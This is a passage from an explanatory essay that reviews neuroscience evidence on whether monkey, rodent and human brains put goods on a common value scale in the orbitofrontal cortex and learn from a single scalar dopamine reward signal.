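| 2 grape or 3 apple | grape | 6 | 3 | 6 | grape |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | apple | 3 | 6 | 6 | apple |

These three variables explained the recorded activity better than the others the experimenters tried, including the total value of the two offers and the difference in value between them. The activity also didn't depend on which side a juice appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it, so the cells weren't simply preparing a movement.

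The chosen value cells come closest to a common scale. In the last two rows of the table, the monkey gets two drops of one juice or six of another, and the cell responds equally to both. But a chosen value exists only once the monkey has chosen, so the choice can't be based on these cells. It could be based on the offer value cells, but each responds to only one juice. In a session with a single pair of juices, a cell tracking the value of apple juice would look just like a cell tracking the number of apple drops.

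Later experiments varied more than the amount, which made that second reading harder to maintain. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe recordings in which OFC activity followed the monkeys' own trade-offs between juice and delay, and between juice and physical effort. In another experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC activity followed that exchange rate too. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compares the OFC with the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, further back on the inner surface of the brain, in the same animals. OFC neurons encoded offer values that included the cost of the action needed to get the juice, while dorsal anterior cingulate neurons did not appear to encode offer values at all.

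Only some of the neurons in these regions are related to value. Hayden and Niv say that most OFC neurons show no relationship with value, and that some of the others fire less as value rises. *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* found that the firing of 46 out of 122 vmPFC neurons (38 per cent) in two monkeys was related to the value of an offer.

### Imaging in people

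Brain scanning can test a wider range of goods than juice, though much more coarsely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of large groups of neurons. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled imaging results from the vmPFC and its neighbours and found that different kinds of reward activated overlapping areas. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) extended this to the whole brain in *The valuation system*, using 206 studies with 3,857 participants.

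Bartra and colleagues found that activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, mostly rose with subjective value. This was true when people faced a decision and when they received the outcome, for money and for primary rewards such as juice. In other regions, including the anterior insula, studies reported both increases and decreases with value. A region that responds to anything exciting, whether a large gain or a large loss, would produce that mixture, so arousal is a poor explanation for the vmPFC signal.

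The pooled results show that the signals are close together, but not that they share a scale. Bartra and colleagues counted a study as reporting activity at a given point if one of its peaks fell within 10 millimetres of that point. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, so it could contain unrelated neurons for food and for money. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also acknowledge that scans of people often find value signals nearer the midline than recordings from monkeys do, and this difference is unexplained.

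Researchers can learn more from the pattern of activity within a region than from its average. They train a program to predict from these patterns how much someone values one kind of good, then test whether it also works for another kind. If it does, the two kinds share at least part of a code. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, report that earlier studies of this kind found separate codes for food and for consumer goods in the medial OFC, and a code common to both higher up in the vmPFC. The brain might therefore value each type of good in its own terms first, then convert those values to a common scale.

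### A scale that shifts with the options

Hayden and Niv's first objection to the neural evidence is that the activity often depends on which other rewards are available. They cite a 1999 experiment in which Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found OFC neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such a signal shows which option the monkey prefers, but not how much either option is worth.

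Padoa-Schioppa and Cai have a different explanation. A neuron's firing rate is limited, yet the same person may choose between ice creams in the morning and cars in the afternoon. If the neuron adjusts its sensitivity to the range of values on offer, it can use its full span of firing rates for both choices. It would then fire weakly for a reward worth 2 when the alternative is worth 3, because 2 is the bottom of the range, and strongly when the alternative is worth 1, because 2 is the top. Tremblay and Schultz saw this pattern, and this explanation doesn't require the neuron to rank the rewards.

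Two options can't distinguish range adaptation from ranking, because both predict a low firing rate for one option and a high rate for the other. Several amounts can. If the offers are 1, 2 and 10 drops, a range-adapting neuron's firing rate should rise by a small step and then a large one, while ranking alone doesn't predict this difference. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that OFC neurons encode value linearly, which favours range adaptation. They add that full adaptation takes at least 10 to 20 trials. Neurons tracking the value of apple juice kept tracking it in the same way when the alternative changed between grape juice and water.

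They call this last property menu invariance and connect it to transitivity. If apple juice has the same value whatever the alternative, choices based on such values can't be circular. Hayden and Niv accept that some studies found stable responses, but say that most found responses that depended on the alternatives. They think a code for relative preference is the simpler explanation. They point out that neurons encoding such a preference can't supply the values for the comparison, because the preference is the result of comparing the options.

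Presenting the options one after the other should let experimenters measure responses to value before the comparison begins. Hayden and Niv describe several such experiments in which responses to the first option correlated with its value, but also carried information about how likely the monkey was to choose it. Responses to the second option correlated with the difference in value between the two. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues likewise found, in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), that many OFC neurons encoded this difference as soon as the second option appeared.

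How much this counts against the common-currency hypothesis depends on what the monkeys were comparing. The brain could compute a graded difference between a juice and a picture only if it had already put both on one scale, so finding such a difference would support the hypothesis. A graded difference between two amounts of the same juice would require only a scale for juice.

### Other things that go along with value

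A neuron that responds to an option's identity rather than its value can easily appear to track value. Suppose it fires at a different rate for each of three juices, for reasons unrelated to the monkey's preferences. There are six possible orders for the three rates. One matches the order of preference and another reverses it, so a third of such neurons would seem to track value, either upwards or downwards. With five juices, this falls to one in sixty. Hayden and Niv think that codes for identity may explain why some OFC neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and many do neither consistently.

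Zhou and colleagues apply this objection to an experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, who trained a program to recognise from OFC activity which of four amounts of juice, between 0.05 and 0.30 ml, a picture stood for. Two different pictures stood for each amount, and the program did better than chance. But it could have done so even if OFC represented the amounts as four separate outcomes with no order. The 2006 juice experiment is less open to this objection, because a chosen value cell has to respond consistently to several amounts of two juices. Zhou and colleagues still consider two dimensions a fairly weak test, partly because long training on a few juices may change how the brain represents them.

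Attention and action are harder to rule out. A valuable option attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous movement, and both affect activity in the regions where researchers look for value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad removed some of the influence of movement by not tying each type of juice to one side. But a monkey can shift its attention without moving its eyes, and an experimenter can't control that.

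Hayden and Niv also raise a problem that better controls wouldn't solve, which is that researchers cannot measure value apart from choice. Tom Schonberg and colleagues have shown that people's preferences can change even though the goods stay the same, for example when an experimenter draws attention to one of them. Activity in the OFC changes when preferences shift in this way. A neuron whose firing follows the new preference might encode a value that has changed, or it might encode preference while the value has stayed the same, and researchers can't tell which from the choices.

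*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, a 2020 paper from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, agrees with Hayden and Niv that behaviour alone can't verify that choices rest on values. The two sides disagree about whether brain data can. Hayden and Niv's objection seems right for correlations, since anything that influences choice will correlate with a value inferred from choice. The objection is weaker against experiments that test whether a brain signal behaves like a quantity, or that change the signal and observe the choices that follow.

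### Does the signal add up?

Hayden and Niv propose an experiment of the first sort. Researchers would show an animal two pictures it has never seen together, each of which signals 0.1 ml of juice, and then a different picture that signals 0.2 ml. If neurons encode value, they should respond similarly to the pair and to the single picture. The animal gets 0.2 ml either way, so a declining appetite for juice couldn't explain a mismatch. And since the pair is new, the animal can't have learned it as a single item.

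A match would be difficult to explain by identity, attention or a plan to move. It would be more convincing if the response stayed the same when an experimenter shifted the animal's preferences without changing the juice. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the test. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the two pictures may compete for attention or the animal may not add their values. A match would also establish a scale only for that juice. To test for a common currency, the pair would have to mix goods. For the monkey in the table, one drop of grape with three drops of apple should produce the same response as two drops of grape.

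Cross and colleagues ran a related experiment with people. Fourteen participants stated how much they would pay for foods, for consumer goods such as books and phone chargers, and for pairs of these. They then lay in a scanner on three separate days and chose between an item or a pair and a sum of money, in more than 900 trials each. The bids themselves fell short of adding up. The best linear fit was

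$$v_{ij} = 0.83 + 0.73\,v_i + 0.73\,v_j,$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are a participant's bids for the two items in dollars and $v_{ij}$ is the bid for the pair. An item worth $3 and another worth $4 would thus fetch about $5.94 together. This isn't evidence against a common currency, because people can want a second snack less once they have the first.

Cross and colleagues used brain scans to test whether the brain represents a pair of items worth $4 in the same way as a single item worth $4. They found no region that handled only pairs or only single items. In several parts of the prefrontal cortex, a program trained on single items could predict the values of pairs, and vice versa. In the vmPFC and parts of the OFC, only the program trained on single items did this reliably. But activity in the vmPFC and medial OFC rose less steeply with value for pairs than for single items, so the same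 dollar value corresponded to different levels of activity.

A process called divisive normalisation would have this effect. It divides the response to each item by the total value present plus a constant σ:

$$z_i = \frac{v_i}{\sigma + v_i + v_j}$$

If σ is 10, raising the value of a lone item from $4 to $5 increases the response from 4/14 to 5/15, or by about 0.048. Adding a dollar to one of two $4 items increases their combined response from 8/18 to 9/19, or by about 0.029. Range adaptation also predicts a shallower slope for pairs, because their values are more spread out, and the experiment couldn't separate the two mechanisms. Single items and pairs came in random order, so the change in slope must have been almost immediate.

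Cross and colleagues conclude that the brain has a general value code whose scale depends on the context, which is a problem for anyone who expects a fixed number of units per dollar. However, participants compared each item or pair with a sum of money equal to their median bid for that category. They never had to choose between an item and a pair, so they could have used a separate scale for each category. Asking people to make that choice would be a better test, because comparing responses on two different scales would lead to mistakes unless something converted one into the other.

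Recordings from monkeys give more support to a common scale. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes experiments with bundles of blackcurrant and grape juice. The experimenters drew indifference curves, which connect the combinations that a monkey likes equally. As the monkeys drank, they tired of grape juice faster than of blackcurrant and gave up less and less blackcurrant for the same amount of grape, which flattened the curves. The responses of OFC neurons followed the flattened curves. A neuron that encoded only the type or amount of juice would not have changed its responses. However, both goods were juices, and range adaptation could still have rescaled the responses in a different set of offers.

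### Silencing and stimulating the OFC

If choices depend on values in the OFC, disabling it should disrupt those choices. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2017), rats chose between two kinds of food pellet by touching one of two screens. A symbol on each screen showed the type of pellet by its shape and the number of pellets by its segments. The experimenters had made neurons in the outer part of the OFC sensitive to light, so they could use light to switch them off while the rat looked at the symbols. Zhou and colleagues report that this did not affect the well-trained rats' exchange rates between pellets, the sharpness of their preferences or the transitivity of their choices.

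The inactivation itself worked, since switching off the same neurons disrupted rats' normal tendency to respond less to a signal for a food that has lost its appeal. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, then inactivated the inner part of the OFC, in case the values were represented there. The rats' choices again did not change, although the inactivation did affect the same animals' performance on a task where each further reward takes more work.

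The OFC did matter when something about the choice was new. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, fed rats one kind of pellet just before the test. This normally changed their choices at once. Rats fed their less preferred pellet chose it less often, but rats fed their favourite chose it even more often. Switching off the OFC removed this pattern. Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, found that rats also needed the outer OFC to establish preferences in the first place. Zhou and colleagues add that rats with the OFC switched off took longer to settle on a preference between pellets they had not seen paired before.

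Electrical stimulation of the monkey OFC appears to support the opposite conclusion. In 2020 experiments by Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and others, monkeys again chose between juices. Changing the activity of OFC neurons changed how appealing the monkeys found each juice and led them to choose differently, according to Washington University School of Medicine, where the team worked. A follow-up, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa's *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), extended the claim to the comparison of those values. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes the recordings and the stimulation together as a "long-sought validation for the construct of value".

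Experiments since 2011 make a difference between species an unlikely explanation for the rat results. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggested that year that the rodent OFC may not be a close counterpart of the primate one, since different rat neurons seemed to encode the amount of food and the delay before it, though they allowed that the tasks might be responsible. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, switched off part of the OFC in mice choosing between juices. The exchange rates became erratic and the choices more variable. They also found the same groups of neurons as in monkeys, except that the mouse cells encoded values by location instead of by type of juice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the OFC and a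 part of the striatum connected to it to make economic decisions.

Zhou and colleagues attribute such exceptions to animals with less experience of the task, or to experiments that artificially overactivate the OFC instead of silencing it. The concern about overactivation is reasonable, because a burst of artificial activity can influence the rest of the brain even if the choice would normally have gone ahead without that region's contribution. But silencing can understate a region's role, because other regions may take over. The monkeys' OFC could therefore be one of several sources of value, able to tip a choice but not necessary for making one.

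Lesion studies in primates fit this view better than they fit the stronger claims on either side. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with damage to the central OFC kept their basic food preferences but had trouble adjusting their choices after eating their fill of one food, much like Gardner's rats. They also cite a study by Nathalie Camille and colleagues in which people with OFC damage chose between combinations of foods. Their choices were intransitive more often than those of healthy people. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as evidence that the damage disrupts how the brain computes or compares value. The lesions were large, so it's hard to say which part of the OFC was responsible.

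### If the OFC isn't always needed, why does it track value?

Zhou and colleagues think the OFC represents the structure of a task, meaning which situation the animal is in and what leads to what. Reward is an important part of that structure, so value would appear in the recordings as one product of it. They trained rats on two alternating sequences of smells. At some positions the smell and the reward were identical in both sequences, so the rat could tell the sequences apart only by remembering what had come before. OFC neurons still distinguished them. In a related task, the experimenters could separate the part of the activity that tracked value from the part that tracked position in the sequence.

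This explains the loss of flexibility after inactivation, since a rat without a map of the task would struggle to use the fact that it has just eaten. But value could still be important to the OFC's function, because a map used for choosing food could well include values, and a region can compute value as well as other things.

Hayden and Niv suggest how value-like activity could arise without any single measurement of value. When a swarm of bees looks for a new home, potential sites differ on roughly 20 features, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately, then returns to advertise the site. The sites compete for supporters, and growing support attracts more. An observer who counted a site's supporters would find that the number correlated with the site's quality, although no bee had measured that quality. Competing groups of neurons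 might work in a similar way.

The example still relies partly on a common scale, because a scout that combines size and wind into one strength of advertisement has traded them off, if only roughly. Sripada raises a similar point about models in which people compare options feature by feature. Suppose one car is £2,000 cheaper and another has a better safety rating. If the model adds these advantages together, it needs a common unit for money and safety, even though it never computes a total value for either car. A shopper who picks the car that is better on more features doesn't need a common unit, but ignores how large each advantage is.

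Researchers have also looked for value signals outside the OFC. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) tested the continuity axiom by finding gambles that each of two macaques valued equally. Neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, responded equally to options that a monkey found equally good. This is good evidence that the brain can put the probability and amount of a reward on one scale, but these are easier to combine than, say, food and company.

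### A common scale for the choice at hand

There is little doubt that brain activity correlates with value. So many studies have found such activity that regions without it are now hard to find, and Zhou and colleagues mention reports of it even in the cerebellum. There is moderately good evidence that the brain uses a common scale within a single task. The findings on chosen value cells, juice bundles and shared codes in human scans would be unlikely if the brain never put unlike goods on one scale. There is much less evidence that the scale stays fixed from one set of options to another, and the human data on pairs count against it.

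The least settled question is whether the brain uses common-scale values to make choices. Some monkeys and rodents choose differently when experimenters interfere with the OFC, but well-trained rats often don't. The inactivation experiments show that not every economic choice depends on values in the OFC, but they don't rule out a common currency elsewhere in the brain. The rats may have been relying on learned tendencies to act, though the experiments don't show that practised choices involve no valuation. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 review, still lists as an open question whether choice always requires an integrated value.

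Sripada's position is closer to Hayden and Niv's than the titles of their papers suggest. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but doubt that it does so by default. Sripada claims only that a common currency operates across many areas of psychology, with possible exceptions, and argues that a mechanism for comparing options need not obey the axioms of expected utility theory. A scale that changes with the options would still count as a common currency in Sripada's sense. The brain could use such a scale to choose between an apple and an orange without assigning a stable value to either, and a researcher trying to extract one utility function from the brain would find that its units kept changing.

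## Does the brain learn from a single reward signal?

An animal whose scale of value shifts from one choice to the next could still learn from a single reward signal. Researchers have mostly tested this by recording from dopamine neurons in the midbrain rather than neurons in the OFC. In simple tasks, these dopamine neurons seem to combine different kinds of reward into one quantity. But they don't all respond alike, and whether this counts against scalar reward depends on what their different signals represent.

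### One step of learning

The usual model of dopamine is the reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), also called the temporal-difference error. Suppose the rat in the corridor is one square from the water spout and predicts a total of 3. It steps to the spout and gets its first drink, worth 2. From there it predicts 2 for the pellet at the far end. With γ = 0.9, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 2 − 3 = 0.8. If the rat adds a tenth of the error to its old prediction, the prediction rises from 3 to 3.08.

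This sum requires water and food to be on one scale. A rat with a vector reward would instead compute a separate error for each. If its prediction of 3 were made up of 1.5 for water and 1.5 for food, the water error would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the food error 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. These also add up to 0.8, so an experimenter who measured only the total couldn't tell the two rats apart. Many methods measure only totals because they average over large numbers of neurons.

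Neuroscientists had several reasons to think that the brain broadcasts δ as a single number. A small number of dopamine neurons supply a large part of the forebrain. Each one branches through roughly a cubic millimetre of the striatum, a structure below the cortex that is important for learning from reward, and the dopamine drifts beyond the synapses that release it. In early experiments, most dopamine neurons also responded similarly to an unexpected reward. However, *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, a modelling study, shows that such a diffuse projection could in principle deliver a usable vector of errors, which weakens the anatomical evidence for a single number.

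### Do dopamine neurons combine different rewards?

*Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014) describes an experiment with rewards that differed in juice type and risk as well as amount. Two monkeys learned what each of six pictures predicted. The reward was blackcurrant juice, a second juice or an even chance of either, and the amount was either fixed at 0.45 ml or equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6 ml. The experimenters then measured how much blackcurrant juice each monkey considered as good as each picture, which put all six on one scale.

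Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant, but one was indifferent to these gambles and the other liked them. When the experimenters showed the pictures one at a time, the responses of 77 dopamine neurons matched these preferences. The responses depended on the type of juice in both monkeys, but on risk only in the monkey that liked the gambles. About two-thirds of the neurons individually followed subjective value.

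Another experiment compared juice with a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut, which tests a common currency better than comparing two juices does. The responses of 15 out of 20 neurons followed the monkey's valuations, whichever kind of reward the picture stood for. *Reward Bases*, which uses the same recordings to test a model with separate predictions for each type of reward, cautions that conclusions from so few neurons in a single monkey need further verification.

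Subjective value explained about 27 per cent of the variation in responses to the juice pictures, and 45 per cent in the food experiment. Much of the rest may be noise, but some could be consistent differences between neurons, which a single line fitted to all of them would hide.

Later work strengthens the case that the signal follows subjective value. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) used choices between gambles to work out how much two monkeys valued each extra bit of juice. The dopamine response to a surprise depended on this value as well as on the physical amount. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) had monkeys bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them. Their bids for the same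 amount varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine responses varied with them.

Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, argues that such a signal drives animals towards the best available rewards. Suppose a monkey expects two drops of juice and gets three. The positive error reinforces whatever it just did and raises its expectation, until three drops no longer excite its dopamine neurons. Since monkeys and rodents repeat actions that excite these neurons, the monkey then has a reason to look for four drops. If the rewards get worse, its expectation falls, so smaller rewards can excite the neurons and restart the process. Schultz suggests that the same mechanism may cause restlessness and greed.

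A monkey that never tries the best lever gets no prediction error from it, so learning could stop before the monkey finds that lever. The mechanism also doesn't show that an animal's goals meet all the conditions for a scalar reward. Schultz reports that monkeys' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, but this leaves out independence, the axiom that people often violate in Allais's problem.

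### A circuit that computes the error

The best recent support for the standard prediction-error model comes from experiments that use light to control neurons in mice. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, instead of giving the mice a reward. One odour was followed by stimulation on 75 per cent of trials, and another was followed by nothing. Over days of training, the first odour began to cause a rise in dopamine, and leaving out the stimulation after it caused a dip, as expected of a prediction error. These effects were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water, perhaps because the researchers stimulated only one side of the brain.

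The training also changed striatal cells called D1 neurons, whose response to the odour grew as a prediction of its value would. To see how dopamine neurons use this input, the experimenters drove the D1 neurons of untrained mice with seven patterns of light, including steady pulses and ramps. Without a reward, δ is γV(s′) − V(s), so each pattern implies a particular error. Suppose V jumps from 0 to 2, stays there and then drops back to 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is +1.8 at the jump, −0.2 at each step on the plateau and −2 at the drop. Dopamine followed this pattern, including the slight dip below baseline during steady stimulation.

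A model with a single temporal-difference step, tested on patterns not used to fit it, explained 81 per cent of the variation in dopamine release and 69 per cent of the variation in the average firing of 55 identified dopamine neurons. More complicated models did no better. In a separate test with real water, Campbell and colleagues silenced the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour that predicted water and much more to the predicted water, but no differently to unexpected water. These results follow from the equation if silencing the region lowers V.

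The experiment shows that mice have a circuit that can compute δ, but since water was the only natural reward, it doesn't show that the circuit puts different rewards on one scale. Stimulating D1 neurons in two other parts of the striatum also produced the same kind of subtraction, though the timing differed. The brain may therefore compute several errors by the same rule, each from a different set of predictions.

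In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, says that the claim about the circuit would be stronger if the stimulation changed the animals' choices. In a related experiment, Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues found that mice do adapt their choices to earn stimulation of dopamine neurons, and that a variant of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, described these choices best. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. This is a large gap in any comparison of dopamine with scalar reward, because the reward hypothesis is about the reward itself, r, not the error computed from it.

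Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals reward prediction errors at all. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues propose that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Namboodiri says their model predicted dopamine release better than the classic error model in each of 11 experiments. Neuroscientist Joe Paton replies that other versions of the error model can explain most of those data. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) also considers the original theory too simple but repairable.

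Namboodiri also worries that the error model could fit any data if researchers can choose its inputs freely. The nucleus accumbens recordings partly address this concern, because the experimenters controlled the input. But it still applies to attempts to explain why dopamine neurons differ from one another.

### Separate errors for features of the task

Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Daw and colleagues showed these differences in detail by imaging 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor while towers appeared on its left and right, then earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, some to its direction of view and others to towers on one side. When the water came, most of the neurons responded in much the same way. Daw told The Transmitter that he was "just so blinded". He had expected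 the classic model to explain the data.

Daw, Witten and colleagues later proposed that each dopamine neuron computes the error for only some features of the situation. Their model treats the predicted value as a sum of contributions from the features, and gives each channel its own part of the prediction and an equal share of the reward. For example, a simplified mouse might have one channel for its position and one for the lead in towers. At first, position contributes 0.5 to the predicted value and the towers contribute 0.3. If we ignore discounting, a trial might go like this:

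| Event | Position error | Tower error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse runs forward, and position now contributes 0.7 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| A tower appears on the leading side, and towers now contribute 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The mouse gets water worth 2, and the trial ends | 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | +0.7 |

The channels differ while the mouse is running, but both respond to the water. The totals match the classic model exactly. In the last row, for example, the total is the reward of 2 minus the whole prediction of 1.3.

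The model also implies that neurons that respond to towers should respond to how each tower changes the chance of reward, not just to the sight of it. A tower on the side with more towers so far makes a correct turn more likely, while one on the other side makes it less likely. The researchers reanalysed the recordings and found that tower-responsive neurons responded much more strongly to towers on the side that was ahead. The effect of expectation on the response to water also varied between neurons, as the model predicts. But the average response was larger after difficult trials, when the mouse had less reason to expect water.

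*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* gives further support by finding dopamine signals specific to visual features in another part of the striatum, though it notes that these signals might instead come from a visual area outside the proposed circuit. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist who favours a different model, told The Transmitter that the feature model fits the data only qualitatively. His criticism seems fair, and it limits what the maze results can prove about the mechanism. Still, they show that varied dopamine responses are not evidence of several goals, because the simulated agent's channels were just as varied even though it learned from a single scalar reward for a correct turn.

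If different parts of the striatum received different prediction errors, the animal would learn differently. Normally, an animal that already expects water after a light learns little about a tone played with the light, because the expected water produces no error. With separate errors for sight and sound, the animal could still learn about the tone, though both would be errors in predicting the same water.

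### Possible amounts and delays

Dopamine neurons could also differ in which possible rewards they predict. The classic model learns an average, so it assigns the same value to a guaranteed six drops and an even chance of two or ten. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind and Harvard proposed that dopamine neurons instead represent the range of possible rewards, an idea called distributional reinforcement learning.

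Some neurons give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones. A neuron that weights both equally settles on a prediction of 6 for the gamble between two and ten drops. One that gives good surprises three times the weight settles on 8, because a good surprise of 2, counted three times, balances a bad one of 6. One with the opposite bias settles on 4. If the animal then gets six drops, the three neurons' errors are 0, −2 and +2. Schultz accepts that dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors, in a way that fits this theory.

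Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, added the delay before the reward. Sousa (2024) describes the model as learning the joint distribution of amounts and times. For example, a neuron that halves the value of a reward for every second of delay assigns a value of 2 both to two drops now and to four drops in a second. A neuron that keeps 90 per cent of the value each second assigns them 2 and 3.6. Together, the two neurons carry information about both the amount and the delay. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, with a separate discount estimate for each.

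In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recorded from neurons in the mouse striatum, which receives these errors. They concluded that the neurons encode more than the average reward, with two types dividing the range of rewards between them. In *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, Matias (2025) proposes that widely branching dopamine neurons can support learning about this range. If so, dopamine neurons can broadcast widely without all sending the same number.

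All of these predictions can come from one scalar reward. In the example, every neuron learns from the same two or ten drops, and the neurons differ only in how they summarise those rewards. However, an animal that knows the whole distribution could avoid variable rewards instead of maximising the average, and a strong enough dislike of variance can violate the axioms behind scalar reward. Paton told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that the earlier results suggested a simple way for the brain "to ascertain risk". Distributional coding could therefore also help an animal pursue goals that can't be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

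### Which reward, as well as how much

If a rat expects vanilla milk and gets chocolate milk that it likes equally well, the prediction error in the classic model should be zero, because the reward is as valuable as the rat expected. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, review evidence that dopamine is also involved in learning about differences like this one, which don't affect value.

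In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) tested this with eight rats that liked chocolate and vanilla milk equally. After smelling an odour, a rat went to one of two wells. One well gave a drop of one flavour after half a second, and the second gave a drop of the other flavour after three seconds. Both also gave a drop of water at five seconds. The experimenters occasionally swapped the delays, sometimes swapping the flavours too.

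When a rat expects vanilla milk at three seconds but gets it after half a second, its dopamine neurons fire more at the early milk. Their firing doesn't dip at three seconds, when nothing arrives, as though the rat knows it has already had its vanilla. If chocolate milk arrives early, firing does dip at three seconds, as though the vanilla were still due. Across 120 neurons, firing at three seconds fell by an average of 0.84 spikes per second when the flavour had changed and 0.07 when it had not. The dip after a flavour change stood out only the first time the expected milk failed to arrive, probably because the rats then learned the new arrangement.

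This difference suggests that the rats had separate expectations about which reward was coming, since one running total for equally good milk couldn't produce it. But early chocolate and early vanilla caused responses of about the same average size, which suggests that the reward signal itself represented the two flavours as equally good.

Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) found in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine neurons in rats can reveal which flavour was unexpected, even though individual neurons may not. They also reported related evidence from people. If the brain uses such patterns to learn what follows what, it learns from more than reward. This would count against the idea that animals learn everything from a scalar reward, but not against their having a scalar goal. For example,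 a rat can learn where the chocolate and vanilla milk are while caring only about the total amount of milk.

### Reward and punishment

Separate channels for good and bad outcomes are more relevant to vector reward, because they divide what the animal cares about and not just what it expects. A valence-partitioned model splits the reward into a benefit $r^+$ and a harm $r^-$, and learns a prediction for each:

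$$\delta^+ = r^+ + \gamma V^+(s') - V^+(s), \qquad \delta^- = r^- + \gamma V^-(s') - V^-(s)$$

Suppose one chamber gives a mouse food worth 5 and a shock worth −5, while another chamber is empty. An agent that learns only the average total values both chambers at 0. A valence-partitioned agent stores the first chamber's benefit of 5 and harm of 5 separately, so it can still avoid that chamber if safety becomes more important. But if it always subtracts harm from benefit at the same rate, its two errors combine into the ordinary δ, and the split doesn't change its goal.

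Some dopamine neurons seem to put reward and punishment on one scale. Schultz reports that punishers inhibit dopamine neurons, as a negative prediction error should. Others don't fit this pattern. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports that mammals have distinct types of dopamine neuron for positive and negative events, and some that respond to both. The Transmitter describes recordings from the tail, or rear, of the striatum, where dopamine responds to threats but not to reward and seems to help mice learn to avoid threats.

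A dopamine response to something unpleasant isn't enough to show a separate punishment signal, since a foot shock is also surprising. Erin Calipari and colleagues found that new stimuli caused the largest release of dopamine, and concluded that dopamine tracks novelty. The findings in the tail of the striatum are harder to explain this way, because dopamine there appears to reinforce avoidance and doesn't respond to reward. They are fairly good evidence for a second teaching signal. But they don't show whether mice trade safety against food at a fixed rate when they have to choose. If mice do, a scalar could still describe their goal.

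Daw, Witten and colleagues don't claim that their feature model explains these cases. Every channel in the model receives a share of the same reward, so the model can't easily produce neurons that respond only to punishment. The researchers also expect differences between distant regions to have other causes, such as separate systems for predicting reward and for controlling movement.

### Food and water

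The most direct test of vector reward would compare signals for different needs in the same animal. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone signaled food at one port and another tone signaled water at a second port. They then made the mice hungry on some days and thirsty on others.

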